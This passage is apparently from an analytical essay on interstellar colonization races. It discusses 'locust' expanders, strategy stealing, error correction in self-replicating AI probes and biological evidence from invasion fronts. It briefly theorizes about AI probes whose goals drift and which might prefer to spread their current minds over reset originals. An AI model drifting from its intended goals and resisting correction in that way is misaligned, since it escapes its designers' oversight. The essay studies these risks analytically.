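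If people divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI does, leaving people with 99 per cent in total. Christiano takes this step from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which is about games where the players' shares always add up to one.

Taylor shows that a minority has no such general guarantee. In one of her games, each player picks one of several actions, and those who pick the most popular action split the prize. A coalition with more than half the players can agree on a randomly chosen action. If there are 100 actions, each outsider has a 1 in 100 chance of matching the coalition's choice, so the outsiders together can expect at most 1 per cent of the prize, even if they are almost half the players. Patient settlers who started as a small minority could be in a similar position if their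 rivals worked together to exclude them.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to act on. He lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which apply to interstellar colonization. People might have to keep fragile human bodies alive, which a rival could threaten. A reckless competitor might use dangerous technologies that cautious settlers would refuse to copy. A competitor that cared little whether the world survived could hold 1 per cent of the resources and demand half by threatening to destroy everything.

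Christiano also considers rivals who care more about the distant future. If the AI spends all its resources on long-term influence and people spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. He treats this as a one-time advantage, but on an open frontier settlers would lose influence again in every generation unless they postponed their other spending, as Shulman's settlers do.

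### What patient settlers would be unwilling to copy

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that locusts are the most worrying exception to strategy stealing. He contrasts them with an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. Like a settler who wants happy lives, that AI needs resources for later, so neither wants to burn up a galaxy to reach the next one a little sooner. If competition pushes them into doing it, both would gain from an agreement to stop, but a locust is happy to burn the galaxy and so has no reason to sign.

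Patient settlers can match a locust's speed while still caring about what they burn. When a sacrifice would win them more than it destroys, they make it and end the race with less than they would otherwise have had. When it would destroy more than it wins, they refuse and lose some territory. The loss of a trillionth of a probe's speed therefore accounts only for the instruction, and the total loss from keeping pace could be much larger. It depends on how much extra speed a settler can gain by burning more. Carlsmith says that he is no expert on the physics, and that some people he knows are optimistic because probes would soon reach a top speed.

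He also concedes that choosing locusts as the rival is slightly unfair. Some possible goals are bound to have an advantage over ours, but that doesn't mean anyone will ever hold them. Still, he thinks competition pushes settlers toward such goals, because those who come to value growth for its own sake may do better than those who value it as a means. A patient settler behaves like a locust for perhaps billions of years, and this kind of goal drift could turn it into one before the time comes to switch.

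A commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that people disagree about strategy stealing partly because they use "values" in two senses. The word can mean a goal that leaves the choice of strategy open, like the paperclip maker's, or a way of living and surviving, as with animals or traditional cultures. Shulman's argument works well for goals that a settler can put off. It works much less well for people whose goal is to live decently along the way, or who would refuse to cheat or exploit others to expand, because they would have to give up what they value to copy their rivals.

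Another comment on the talk warned that a race to launch probes might disadvantage people who want to reflect first. They could launch immediately and send orders after the probes once they had reflected, but they may have no way to undo the launch if they conclude it was a mistake.

The patient settlers must also be able to keep what they claim. One commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage in space, as Hanson assumes, at about 80 per cent, and estimated that unrestrained competition with locusts would therefore lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. The estimate is an intuition, and the commenter acknowledged the serious objection that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they cannot dodge. Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people assert that defence will win. If it doesn't, patient settlers would have to keep arming themselves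 long after the land rush, against opponents who would never agree to disarm.

In 2012, when a commenter raised the possibility of attackers, Shulman replied that they might interfere mainly with very slow plans, such as using a star's energy over trillions of years to compute more efficiently in a colder universe. Settlers who could not hold an oasis that long could still use it up quickly on computation. They would get less from it than they had hoped, but not all of its resources would be spent on the race to expand.

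Carlsmith does not assume that a universe full of locusts would be worthless. Locusts have to build spacecraft and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and consciousness might come with that intelligence. He still thinks the outcome could be bad enough that nobody should leave the competition unchecked. He thinks the best futures probably require someone to prevent locusts from arising or to stop them from growing powerful. He is frightened by how much control this would take, because it could bring tyranny or stagnation, and he is unsure that anyone could exercise it for long.

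## The case that one AI's probes would not compete with one another

If every probe came from a single AI, locusts might never arise. The probes would start as copies of one design with one goal, so frontier selection would have no heritable differences in speed to act on.

### Goals that refer to their holder

Identical probes can still race one another if their goal is self-referring, meaning that it mentions whoever holds it. Two exact copies of a selfish man would quarrel over his house, because each would want it for himself. Similarly, when a probe copies the goal of increasing "my resources", the word "my" comes to refer to the copy, so the two probes have different goals even though their files are identical. An impersonal goal, such as filling as many star systems as possible with happy lives, stays the same whoever holds it.

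In a hypothetical example, two colonies founded by the same AI have each sent a probe towards an oasis that holds 100 units of resources. At the normal pace, either probe is equally likely to land first. Either colony can burn 30 units of its own resources to speed up its probe, which will then land first unless the other colony does the same.

| Who hurries | Left for a goal that both share | Left, on average, for the first colony |
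|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 50 |
| First colony only | 70 | 70 |
| Second colony only | 70 | 0 |
| Both | 40 | 20 |

If the colonies have an impersonal goal, each one that hurries wastes 30 units, whatever the other does. If each colony instead wants resources for itself, it always gains 20 units by hurrying, so both hurry and together waste 60 units.

Two exact copies of an AI might avoid racing each other by reasoning that they will make the same choice, so either both will hurry or neither will. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and it becomes less convincing as the copies' circumstances diverge.

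Copies with an impersonal goal can still interfere with each other. They may disagree about which of them would make better use of an oasis because they have seen different things, or they may send two probes where one would do. A rule written into every probe before launch, such as leaving each star to the nearest colony, would prevent most of this waste.

### A singleton without a ruler

Shared values are enough to make a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so a fleet of probes with one impersonal goal could form one even if orders from home always arrived too late to matter. Bostrom also describes a moral code that is self-enforcing because its followers favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can check on each other, outsiders gain by joining.

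Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, and to technologies such as surveillance and AI. He adds that cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to form. A singleton that formed after independent colonies had left would also be too late to keep them from racing one another.

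Bostrom refers readers to his longer paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, for the case that evolution need not lead anywhere desirable. Assadi recounts Bostrom's extreme example of digital minds that lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them compete.

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could also choose to increase its internal diversity by using evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the most successful. On an interstellar frontier, this would restore the variation that selection needs. He also sees a reason to want diversity, because if a singleton goes bad, its whole civilization does too, and no neighbouring society is left to overtake it or serve as a model for reform. Uniform probes may not compete with one another, but they would carry any mistake in the original goal to every star they settled.

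The argument covers only probes from the same source. Assadi passes on a remark by the researcher Lukas Finnveden that competition becomes a problem again whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

### How digital copying resists mutation

Living things vary partly because cells make mistakes when they copy DNA. Computers can find and repair copying mistakes in data. A probe could carry several copies of its instructions and compare them bit by bit, keeping the value that most copies share. It could also use a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, which almost always changes if the file does. A 256-bit checksum would miss random damage about once in 10⁷⁷ cases.

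Suppose a probe carries five copies and that, by the time it lands, random faults have corrupted each one independently with a probability of one in a million. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are corrupt. Any particular three all fail with probability (10⁻⁶)³, and there are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so

chance that the majority is corrupt ≈ 10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷

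If probes settle 10¹¹ stars, roughly the number in the Galaxy, the expected number of failures is 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹⁷, or 10⁻⁶. The chance that any colony in the Galaxy would start with corrupted instructions is therefore about one in a million. The last column of the table extends the calculation to Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies, assuming each has as many stars as ours.

| Copies carried | Chance of failure per landing | Expected failures, one galaxy | Expected failures, all reachable galaxies |
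|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3 | 6 billion |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.000001 | 20,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.07 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00000025 |

Five copies would be enough for one galaxy but not for all of them, while nine would be enough for all. These figures are conservative, because three damaged copies would rarely contain the same error. If their errors differed, no wrong version would have a majority, and the probe could shut itself down. A lineage could easily tolerate that loss, since 999 of every 1,000 probes already die on the way in the worked example of Hanson's model.

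The probe also has to replace damaged copies regularly. If a lineage crossed the Galaxy in 10,000 hops without replacing any, each copy would have about a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt by the end, and the majority would be wrong in about one lineage in 100,000. Rewriting all five copies from the majority at every landing reduces that risk to about one in 10¹³ over the whole crossing.

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make a broader claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Assadi defines as AI that can do almost all human labour better or more cheaply than people can. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, far into the future. Institutions built on AGI could then, with high probability, pursue those values competently for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.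 Even millions of years would be long enough to cross the Galaxy, which takes about 750,000 years at 0.133c, the frontier speed in the worked example. They leave open whether anyone would use the technology this way.

Assadi gives further reasons to expect such stability. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AGI need not age. It could also respond intelligently to physical threats to the computers that store its values.

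### Faults that strike every copy at once

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the five copies fail independently. A flaw in the program that compares the copies could make a probe accept the same wrong version every time. A rival might tamper with all five, or the home system might send out a mistaken update that every probe copies accurately.

If an event of this kind altered all five copies in the same way once in a billion landings, it would produce 100 altered colonies among 10¹¹ stars, compared with a millionth of a colony from independent faults. Extra copies do not protect against a shared cause, so designers would need different kinds of hardware and separately written checking programs to prevent one mistake from affecting every copy. They would have to keep shared faults below one in 10¹¹ landings to expect fewer than one altered colony in the Galaxy.

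### Goal drift

Goal drift is a change in what a probe pursues, caused by learning, reinterpretation or self-modification. For example, a colony instructed to fill star systems with happy lives might conclude, after two centuries of building and thinking, that very simple machines can be happy, and fill its system with them. Its instructions would still pass every checksum, because only the colony's understanding of them would have changed.

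A commenter in the online discussion *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* raises this difficulty with the idea that a well-designed AI could rely on error-correcting codes to stay aligned until the heat death of the universe. The commenter says the idea credits the codes with a "magical quality" across levels of abstraction. The codes preserve stored bits, but the AI's behaviour also depends on everything that interprets them.

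The difficulty is less serious if the AI stores its goals in a separate file from the knowledge and skills that it improves by learning, because protecting that file removes much of the danger. If the same network holds both, anything the AI learns might shift its goals a little.

Assadi suggests that people might undo drift by resetting an AGI to an earlier state. Similarly, a probe could carry a sealed copy of the original mind and wake it at every landing. Drift would then last for one generation at most, about 260 years in the worked example. But each colony would have to do without what its ancestors had learned, or find a way to use their knowledge without adopting their values. A colony whose goals had changed might also prefer to launch copies of its current mind instead of the original.

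Easy copying can even speed up change. Assadi describes a possible future in which digital minds compete without control, and people or the minds themselves keep modifying them to suit their tasks. Such minds could evolve quickly, perhaps becoming more focused on their work or more afraid of doing it badly. Digital storage therefore slows evolution only if the copying system also prevents deliberate changes from spreading.

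In his 2008 chapter, Hanson gives another reason to expect drift. Communication is much easier over short distances than long ones, so a mind can stay coherent more easily in one place than across many. Over a hop of 34.5 light-years, for example, a question and its answer take 69 years. Hanson expects that even a million years from now, local beliefs, goals and plans will influence local actions more than distant ones do. Tensions between local and distant aims would then lead to something like conflict, persuasion and deals.

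Two probes can keep the same goal without communicating, just as two copies of a book keep the same text. Distance matters more for goals that each colony must interpret. Colonies that could confer might notice their interpretations diverging, but at interstellar distances each would have settled on its own interpretation long before the others replied.

Hanson allows that colonists could stay uniform. He imagines a strong, stable central government that keeps them all close to one standard personality for a million years. Each colonist would have to work hard to prevent wider variation in its neighbours, its descendants and even its own future selves. Colonization would then be slow if they all wanted it to be. An AI that relied on perfect copying alone would be attempting the same uniformity without that constant effort.

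### Whether the probes would wear out

Errors can also build up in a probe's machinery. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that these errors would eventually end a lineage of probes even if their software stayed intact. He proposes this to explain why we have found no alien probes in the solar system. He thinks the asteroid belt would suit them well, but NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of any at Vesta or Ceres, the belt's two largest objects.

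Kowald takes the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists worked out that if ribosomes' accuracy is below a critical level, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which is called an error catastrophe. Above that level, where cells normally operate, the error rate settles down. A probe's factories likewise make the parts for the next factories, and their cutting, welding and weighing are never perfectly accurate.

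He illustrates the decline with a deliberately simple model. After n generations, a probe's working condition S, which starts at 1, is

S = qⁿ

where q is the fraction that survives each replication. The time needed to build the next probe is

T = k / (S − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the condition below which replication fails. Unlike T in Hanson's model, this T leaves out the flight. Kowald assumes a 5 per cent loss per generation, failure at 10 per cent of the original condition and an initial building time of 500 years. The stars are 5 light-years apart, and the probes fly at a hundredth of light speed.

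Replication breaks down after 45 generations, so the probes never get beyond 225 light-years. They take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. Reducing the loss to one part in 1,000 would extend the limit to about 11,500 light-years, still a small part of the Galaxy.

This decline is built into the formula, since any q below 1 eventually leads to failure. The model contains nothing like the stable error rate of living cells. A different rule shows how stability could arise:

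new tools' error = a + b × (old tools' error)

Here a is the error that even perfect tools would introduce, and b is the share of their own error that tools pass on. If a is 1 per cent and b is one half, the error settles at 2 per cent. If b is 1.1, the error reaches about 16 per cent after ten generations and 57 per cent after twenty.

Measuring parts against the blueprint, not the old tools, keeps b low. Machinists can make surfaces flatter than any they start with by scraping three metal plates against one another in pairs, so accurate machines can come from less accurate ones.

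Kowald agrees that engineers could, in principle, build probes that avoid an error catastrophe, but he argues that nobody would want to. More accuracy means rejecting more parts and building more quality checks, so the probe takes longer to copy itself. He thinks accidents and disease would limit the designers' lives to about a thousand years on average even without ageing, so they would prefer quick results from nearby stars to a probe that could go on for ever.

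That motive is much weaker for an AI that does not age and cares about distant galaxies. Competition would also favor accurate copying. Suppose another civilization builds probes that take 700 years to copy themselves instead of 500 but never deteriorate. If both start together and fly at the same speed, the accurate probes take the lead by the twelfth hop, only 60 light-years out. Kowald's explanation therefore works only if every civilization that could reach us chose the less accurate design.

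*A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) raises two practical problems that better quality control might not solve. The first is whether a probe could make every part it needs from local matter, without bringing supplies it cannot make, which the essay calls "vitamins". Insulation for wires and packaging for computer chips, for example, might be hard to produce without organic materials. The second is whether any material could survive 10,000 years or more in transit. The metallurgist suspects that these limits make replication much harder than most people suppose, but asks whether anyone has worked out the full process even for turning raw asteroid material into finished iron parts. Ageing would matter a great deal on a journey to another galaxy, though perhaps not much on a 69-year flight like those in the worked example.

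Neither argument is a reason to expect a race. A probe with worn-out machinery builds more slowly, so it falls behind its relatives. If all probes wore out, both racing lineages and a single AI's probes would stop expanding.

### What a deviant lineage would need

A deviant lineage can take over the frontier only if an altered probe arises and still works. Its descendants must inherit the change and expand faster than the unaltered probes around them. Enough unclaimed space must also remain for their advantage to accumulate.

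The table gives invented figures for a galaxy of 10¹¹ colonies. The first column covers a shared copying fault that occurs once in a billion landings. The second covers goal drift that affects one colony in a million while it is at the frontier. Each row gives the number of altered colonies that meet its condition and every condition above it.

| Condition | Copying fault | Goal drift |
|---|---|---|
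| Arises | 100 | 100,000 |
| Still works | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Passes the change on | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Expands faster | 0.0005 | 100 |

Drift does better than random change mainly because it leaves a mind competent. A random change to a complicated program usually breaks it, and the table assumes that only one altered probe in 1,000 still works. A mind that has reasoned its way to a new goal can still run a factory. Resets at each landing would help a good deal. If they let only one drifted colony in 10,000 pass on its new goal, the last figure in the second column would fall from 100 to 0.1.

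Accurate copying makes deviant probes rarer, but it also preserves any that arise. If a goal changes before a colony stores the instructions for its next probes, the checksums and voting that protected the old goal will protect the new one.

A deviant might differ only in how long it builds before launching, rather than being a locust with an entirely new goal. Hanson distinguishes fixed habits of this kind from a personality that wants to win at any cost and calculates how. Such a personality would adapt when the frontier reached a region with fewer oases, where a fixed habit might fail.

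How much faster a deviant could expand depends on the AI's own plan. If the AI already sends its probes outward at the fastest sustainable pace, no deviant can improve on it. But an AI without rivals has little reason to use resources for speed, and the more it saves by not racing, the bigger the advantage for a deviant that does race. In the worked example, an all-out racer needs about 90 generations to get one hop ahead of colonies that set aside a tenth of their resources, but only five to get one hop ahead of colonies that set aside nine tenths.

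Deviants that appear late have less time to use that advantage. When a front spreads across a disc from its centre, half of all colonies lie in the outer 29 per cent of the radius. A deviant that appears far behind the frontier has worse prospects because it starts among occupied oases.

### Whether one deviant is enough

Even Hanson's one or two all-out racers would need many generations to shape the frontier, and a single lineage is especially likely to die out in the first few. In the worked example, colonies lose every probe they launch so often that more than half of all lineages are gone after two generations. A small advantage in speed does little to protect a lineage from such bad luck, so an AI's fleet might produce many deviants before one became established.

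A deviant that survived would still have to spread sideways to take over a long front, and the other colonies could respond. News of it would travel at the speed of light, while its descendants would advance at about 0.13c. A colony 1,000 light-years away could hear of the deviant some 6,500 years before its descendants arrived. If the other colonies recognized the danger, they could also expand at full speed, as patient settlers do, and return to their shared goal later. The deviant lineage might then hold only a small part of the Galaxy, but the others might still lose much of what they had saved by not racing.

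## Whether moving fronts select for speed: evidence from living populations

The evidence comes from toads, beetles, plants and bacteria spreading into empty territory, since no one has observed probes competing. Organisms at the front often come to travel farther than their ancestors did, and the front speeds up, as frontier selection predicts. In controlled experiments, though, most gains are small, and chance strongly influences what happens at a thinly populated edge.

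### Spatial sorting

In each generation, the individuals that travel farthest end up at the edge of the range, where they breed with one another because few slower ones are nearby. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, call this process spatial sorting.

If a toad with unusual endurance reaches the edge and mates with one that travels in unusually straight lines, some of their offspring will inherit both traits and outpace both parents. Those offspring will find equally fast mates at the new edge, and after enough generations the animals there can be faster than any in the founding population. This can happen without new mutations, because breeding combines genes that different animals already carried.

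Unlike ordinary natural selection, spatial sorting doesn't require fast animals to survive or reproduce better than slow ones. Shine and colleagues showed this with a computer model in which an animal's tendency to move had no effect on how many offspring it left. Genes for moving had become common at the front after 100 generations of expansion, while 500 generations in a fully settled space produced no net selection for or against moving.

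Both processes can act at once on a real front, because the first arrivals often find more food and fewer competitors. They would also act together in Hanson's model, where a faster lineage gets ahead and claims the oases that let it reproduce.

### Toads and other invaders

The best-known case is the cane toad, which Australians introduced in 1935 to control insect pests in sugar-cane fields. *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips, Brown and colleagues, 2006) argued that over the generations the toads had become better at dispersing, or moving away from where they hatched. A graph from the paper, reproduced in the blog post *Welcome, toad overlords* (2006), shows the rate of advance rising substantially from 1935 onwards. The front now moves about five times as fast as in the early years, according to *Comparisons through time and space suggest rapid evolution of dispersal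 behaviour* (Alford, Brown and colleagues), while a 2026 review, *Living on the Edge*, gives a fourfold increase.

Toads at the front tend to have longer legs. Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010), in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, found that these toads had more endurance than toads from a long-settled area but were no faster. They also moved more often, went farther each time and followed straighter paths. Part of the difference is heritable, and the offspring of front toads also travel in straighter lines.

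Shine and colleagues report that the traits that help toads disperse also cause spinal injuries, and that the most mobile toads die at higher rates. This suggests that sorting accounts for much of the toads' mobility, because natural selection alone would not usually favour a trait that shortens lives. Shine and colleagues add that nobody has enough data to separate the effects of the two processes, even in toads.

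More recent fieldwork supports the same conclusion. The beetle *Merizodus soledadinus* is invading the sub-Antarctic Kerguelen Islands. *Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion* (2025) compared beetles from the front with beetles from the place where the invasion began. Those at the front were larger and travelled farther. Beetles from a site settled at an intermediate date fell in between.

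The evidence is less clear for the northern tamarisk beetle, released in North America to control an invasive shrub. Females at the range edge laid more eggs and began laying younger, but dispersal had increased only under certain conditions, mainly among unmated males reared at low density. *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion* concludes that sorting had only weak effects in this beetle.

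Each of these invasions happened only once, in a landscape that changed along the way. A front may speed up because it reaches better habitat, or because its founders happened to carry unusual genes. To rule out these causes, experimenters need many replicates of the same expansion.

### What sets the speed of a front

The standard formula for a front's speed dates from 1937, when Ronald Fisher and a group led by Andrei Kolmogorov each studied this equation:

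∂u/∂t = ru(1 − u/K) + D ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the population density at position x and time t, r is the population's growth rate without crowding, K is the highest density the land supports, and D measures how quickly individuals spread out. The first term on the right describes reproduction, which slows as the land fills up, and the second describes movement from crowded places to emptier ones.

At the very edge, the population is so thin that crowding hardly matters, so the growth term is simply ru. Suppose that the density there falls off with distance as exp(−k(x − vt)), where v is the speed of the front and a larger k means a steeper edge. Substituting this into the equation gives

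v = r/k + Dk

This is smallest when k = √(r/D), and a population that starts from a limited area settles at that smallest speed:

v = 2√(rD)

Doubling either the growth rate or the dispersal rate therefore multiplies the speed by √2, an increase of about 41 per cent. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the speed unchanged. K does not appear in the formula, so the front's speed does not depend on how many individuals the settled land behind it can hold.

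Déforet, Carmona-Fontaine and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution at the Edge of Expanding Populations*, extended the equation to two competing types. They found that a newcomer takes over the edge only if it would expand faster on its own than the resident type does. This matches Hanson's condition for probes. The newcomer's share of the edge grows at the rate

(v₂² − v₁²) / 4D₂

where 1 stands for the resident and 2 for the newcomer. A mutant that disperses twice as fast can afford to lose anything up to half of its growth rate. If it loses more than that, the resident keeps the edge.

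They tested the rule on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that swarms across soft gel by beating a whip-like flagellum. Swarming colonies repeatedly produce mutants called hyperswarmers, which have several flagella because of a point mutation in one gene. Hyperswarmers disperse about twice as fast but grow about 10 per cent slower, so rD is about 1.8 times as large and the formula predicts a front about 34 per cent faster.

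The experimenters mixed ordinary bacteria and hyperswarmers ten to one and filmed the colony as it spread. The hyperswarmers soon reached the edge and dominated it. Their share of the outermost millimetre grew at a rate of 0.39 per hour, doubling about every 1.8 hours while they were rare, in agreement with the theory. The ordinary bacteria grow faster and win in a well-mixed liquid, where dispersal brings no benefit, but they failed to take over a hyperswarmer colony when the experimenters planted them in one.

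In other trials, Déforet and colleagues planted hyperswarmers at various distances behind the edge of an ordinary colony. Distance mattered more than numbers, and they calculated that hyperswarmers had to be about 2.7 times as numerous to do equally well for each extra 1.1 millimetres behind the edge.

These results support the idea that a front favours organisms that give up something else for speed, but they do not show that it favours dispersal no matter what is lost. The theoretical paper *Range Expansion of Heterogeneous Populations* (2014) also finds that the most successful types balance reproduction with movement. In *Escherichia coli*, another bacterium, faster swimming comes with slower growth, and *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space* reports that this trade-off limits how fast a population can evolve to migrate. Nothing observed in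 these studies is as extreme as Hanson's settlers, who give up everything that does not help them grow or travel.

### Experiments with and without evolution

Three research groups ran many small expansions side by side and stopped half of the populations from evolving. Each population spread along a row of containers, so the researchers could compare how far the evolving and non-evolving populations had gone after the same number of generations.

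Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, used thale cress, a small plant that mostly fertilizes itself. They started with equal numbers of 14 genetic types in a pot at one end of a row. In the evolving populations, seeds grew where they fell. In the other populations, they replaced each generation's seedlings with plants drawn at random from the original 14 types. This kept the number of plants the same but removed any advantage one type had gained. Some rows were continuous, and others had gaps of 4, 8 or 12 times the average distance a seed travels.

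Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread through a line of 144 connected dishes, each containing seven black-eyed peas. The beetles had two hours to move in each generation. In nine populations, they bred wherever they had arrived. In another nine, the experimenters first shuffled the beetles at random among the occupied dishes, so that a beetle at the front was no more likely than any other to be a strong disperser. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used a similar method with flour beetles in 60 landscapes.

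| Experiment | Organism | Generations | Gain from evolution | Variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Thale cress | 6 | 11% farther without gaps, 200% farther with the widest gaps | Lower |
| Ochocki and Miller | Bean beetle | 10 | 8.9% farther | Variance in speed 41 times as large |
| Weiss-Lehman and colleagues | Flour beetle | 8 | 6% faster | Variance in distance almost doubled |

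Evolution sped up the front in every experiment, but usually not by much. The 11 per cent gain for plants without gaps was only marginally significant, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6 per cent of the time. For the flour beetles, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 11.6 per cent.

In the flour beetles, slower growth offset some of the benefit of better dispersal. Under uncrowded conditions, beetles descended from the front dispersed about 35 per cent more than those from shuffled populations, though the estimate is imprecise. Their growth rate was 9.9 per cent lower. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues put these changes into the formula 2√(rD) and got a gain in speed of at most 13 per cent. They expected the real gain to be smaller, partly because the changes had taken all eight generations to develop.

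Plants facing wide gaps were the exception, spreading three times as far when they could evolve. Wider gaps slowed the non-evolving populations but had no significant effect on the speed of the evolving ones. Of these settings, this one is the most like interstellar space. To cross a gap, a population must first grow crowded enough to release many seeds, so that a few get across, much as a colony in Hanson's model builds up its resources before launching many probes. Plants that produced more seeds when crowded therefore had an advantage, as did tall plants, whose seeds travelled farther.

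Strong selection at a frontier can change a population's genetic makeup while barely speeding up its advance. Williams and colleagues found that the mix of plant types changed about as much in continuous rows as in fragmented ones, but the effect on speed was far smaller in the continuous rows.

### Chance at the edge

Most of an expanding population's future territory will belong to descendants of the few individuals at its edge, so luck matters more there than in the interior. Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2007), using two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in fluorescent colour. They mixed the strains thoroughly and let the colony grow outward. It soon divided into single-colour sectors, because random fluctuations within a thin band of cells at the edge determined which strain left descendants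 in each direction.

These experiments used flat colonies. Few experiments have studied expansion in three dimensions, as García Vázquez, Mitarai and Jauffred (2024) note in *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers*. A wave of probes would be nearly flat within a galaxy's disc but three-dimensional between galaxies.

A gene can therefore spread with the front merely because its carriers happened to be there, which biologists call gene surfing. Even harmful genes can spread this way. *On the accumulation of deleterious mutations during range expansions* (Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues, 2013) simulated an expansion in which 90 per cent of the mutations that affected fitness were harmful. In the long-settled core, natural selection removed harmful mutations and spread useful ones, so fitness rose. At the front, harmful mutations built up faster than useful ones, and fitness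 steadily fell. With the settings used, fitness at the front would fall if at least 57 per cent of such mutations were harmful.

The damage also lasts, because most later populations descend from ancestors who lived at the front. In a simulated habitat that took about 800 generations to fill, the effect was still visible 5,000 generations after the expansion began. Very harmful mutations did not build up, because selection removed them even at the front.

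Peischl and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in people, because populations outside Africa descend from a long expansion. More than 27 per cent of the genetic variants found only in non-Africans were probably harmful, compared with 21 per cent of those found only in Africans. A drop in population could also have caused an excess of harmful variants, but in their simulations it had to be unrealistically deep and long to match the effect of an expansion.

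Their model shows fitness falling at the front but leaves out any effect of that fall on the front's speed. In principle, lower fitness should slow the front, since it usually means slower growth. The flour beetles may be an example. Their growth rate fell at the edge, and Weiss-Lehman and colleagues think surfing is a likelier cause than a trade-off with dispersal, because the two traits were almost uncorrelated. Even so, the evolving populations spread faster on average, so better dispersal more than made up for the slower growth.

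Chance also makes the outcome of any single expansion hard to predict. Most of the evolving bean-beetle populations spread faster than most of the shuffled ones, but the two slowest populations in the experiment were evolving ones. Their leading dishes often held only one or two beetles, and some populations evolved to disperse less. Williams (2019) compared the experiments and found that evolution made the spread of thale cress less variable, but had little effect on that variability in spider mites or in flour beetles in a harsh environment.

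### Fronts that favour slow movers

The formula 2√(rD) assumes that individuals reproduce fastest where population density is lowest. Many organisms do better near others of their kind, for example because they hunt together or release substances that make food easier to absorb. An individual that moves far ahead of such a population may fail to reproduce at all.

Korolev (2015), in *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations*, found that slower dispersers can have an advantage over faster ones when growth is cooperative in this sense. In his simulations, selection at the moving front gradually reduced dispersal until the invasion stopped.

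Cooperation can also help a front advance. *P. aeruginosa* cells can secrete a substance that lets a swarming colony slide across a gel. According to *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, colonies that secrete it cover more area than colonies that do not, even though secreting cells are at a disadvantage in mixed groups. Colonies spread farthest at an intermediate level of secretion, because too much uses energy that the cells need for growth.

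Whether probes would behave like Korolev's cooperators depends on whether a lone colony can manage without neighbours. Hanson assumes it can. If a new colony needed parts that only an established system could make, probes that flew too far ahead would fail, and selection might favour shorter hops and a slower frontier.

### What carries over to probes

In living populations, the faster types usually take over the front when differences in speed are heritable and the territory ahead is empty. But probes differ from living things in where their variation comes from, how they reproduce, how many generations they have and whether anyone plans ahead.

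The plants and beetles were varied from the start. The plant experiment began with 14 types, and the bean beetles came from a mixture of ten inbred lines from different parts of the world. New mutations probably contributed little in six to ten generations. These experiments are therefore a guide to a race among several founding groups with different designs, not to the expansion of one AI's identical probes. The hyperswarmers are a better comparison for identical probes, because they arose from an ordinary strain in dozens of repeated experiments. But a bacterial colony contains an enormous number of cells that copy their DNA imperfectly, while digital error correction could make copying errors extremely rare among probes.

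Probes also have no equivalent of mating, unless their makers provide one. In toads and beetles, sexual reproduction brings together speed genes from different parents, so animals at the edge can become faster than any of their ancestors. A probe copies its whole design, so its lineage gets faster only if something in that design changes. Thale cress is closer to probes because its types breed almost as clones. Ochocki and Miller suggest that in such populations the fastest lineage takes over, which is all Hanson's argument requires. Such a takeover would explain why evolution made the plants' spread more predictable.

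Colonies could still exchange designs by radio. A better engine might then spread among lineages with different goals, and the differences in speed between them would shrink. Selection would have less variation in speed to act on, although it could still favour colonies that devoted more resources to launching.

An interstellar race could last for thousands of generations, much longer than any of these experiments, but the percentages from the beetles can't be projected that far. Sorting among existing types stops producing gains once the best types hold the front, and a probe that already flies at half the speed of light can't speed up fivefold as the toads did. Journeys between galaxies involve far fewer generations, but the results from plants facing wide gaps suggest that six generations may be enough for a large effect, provided the competitors differ at the start.

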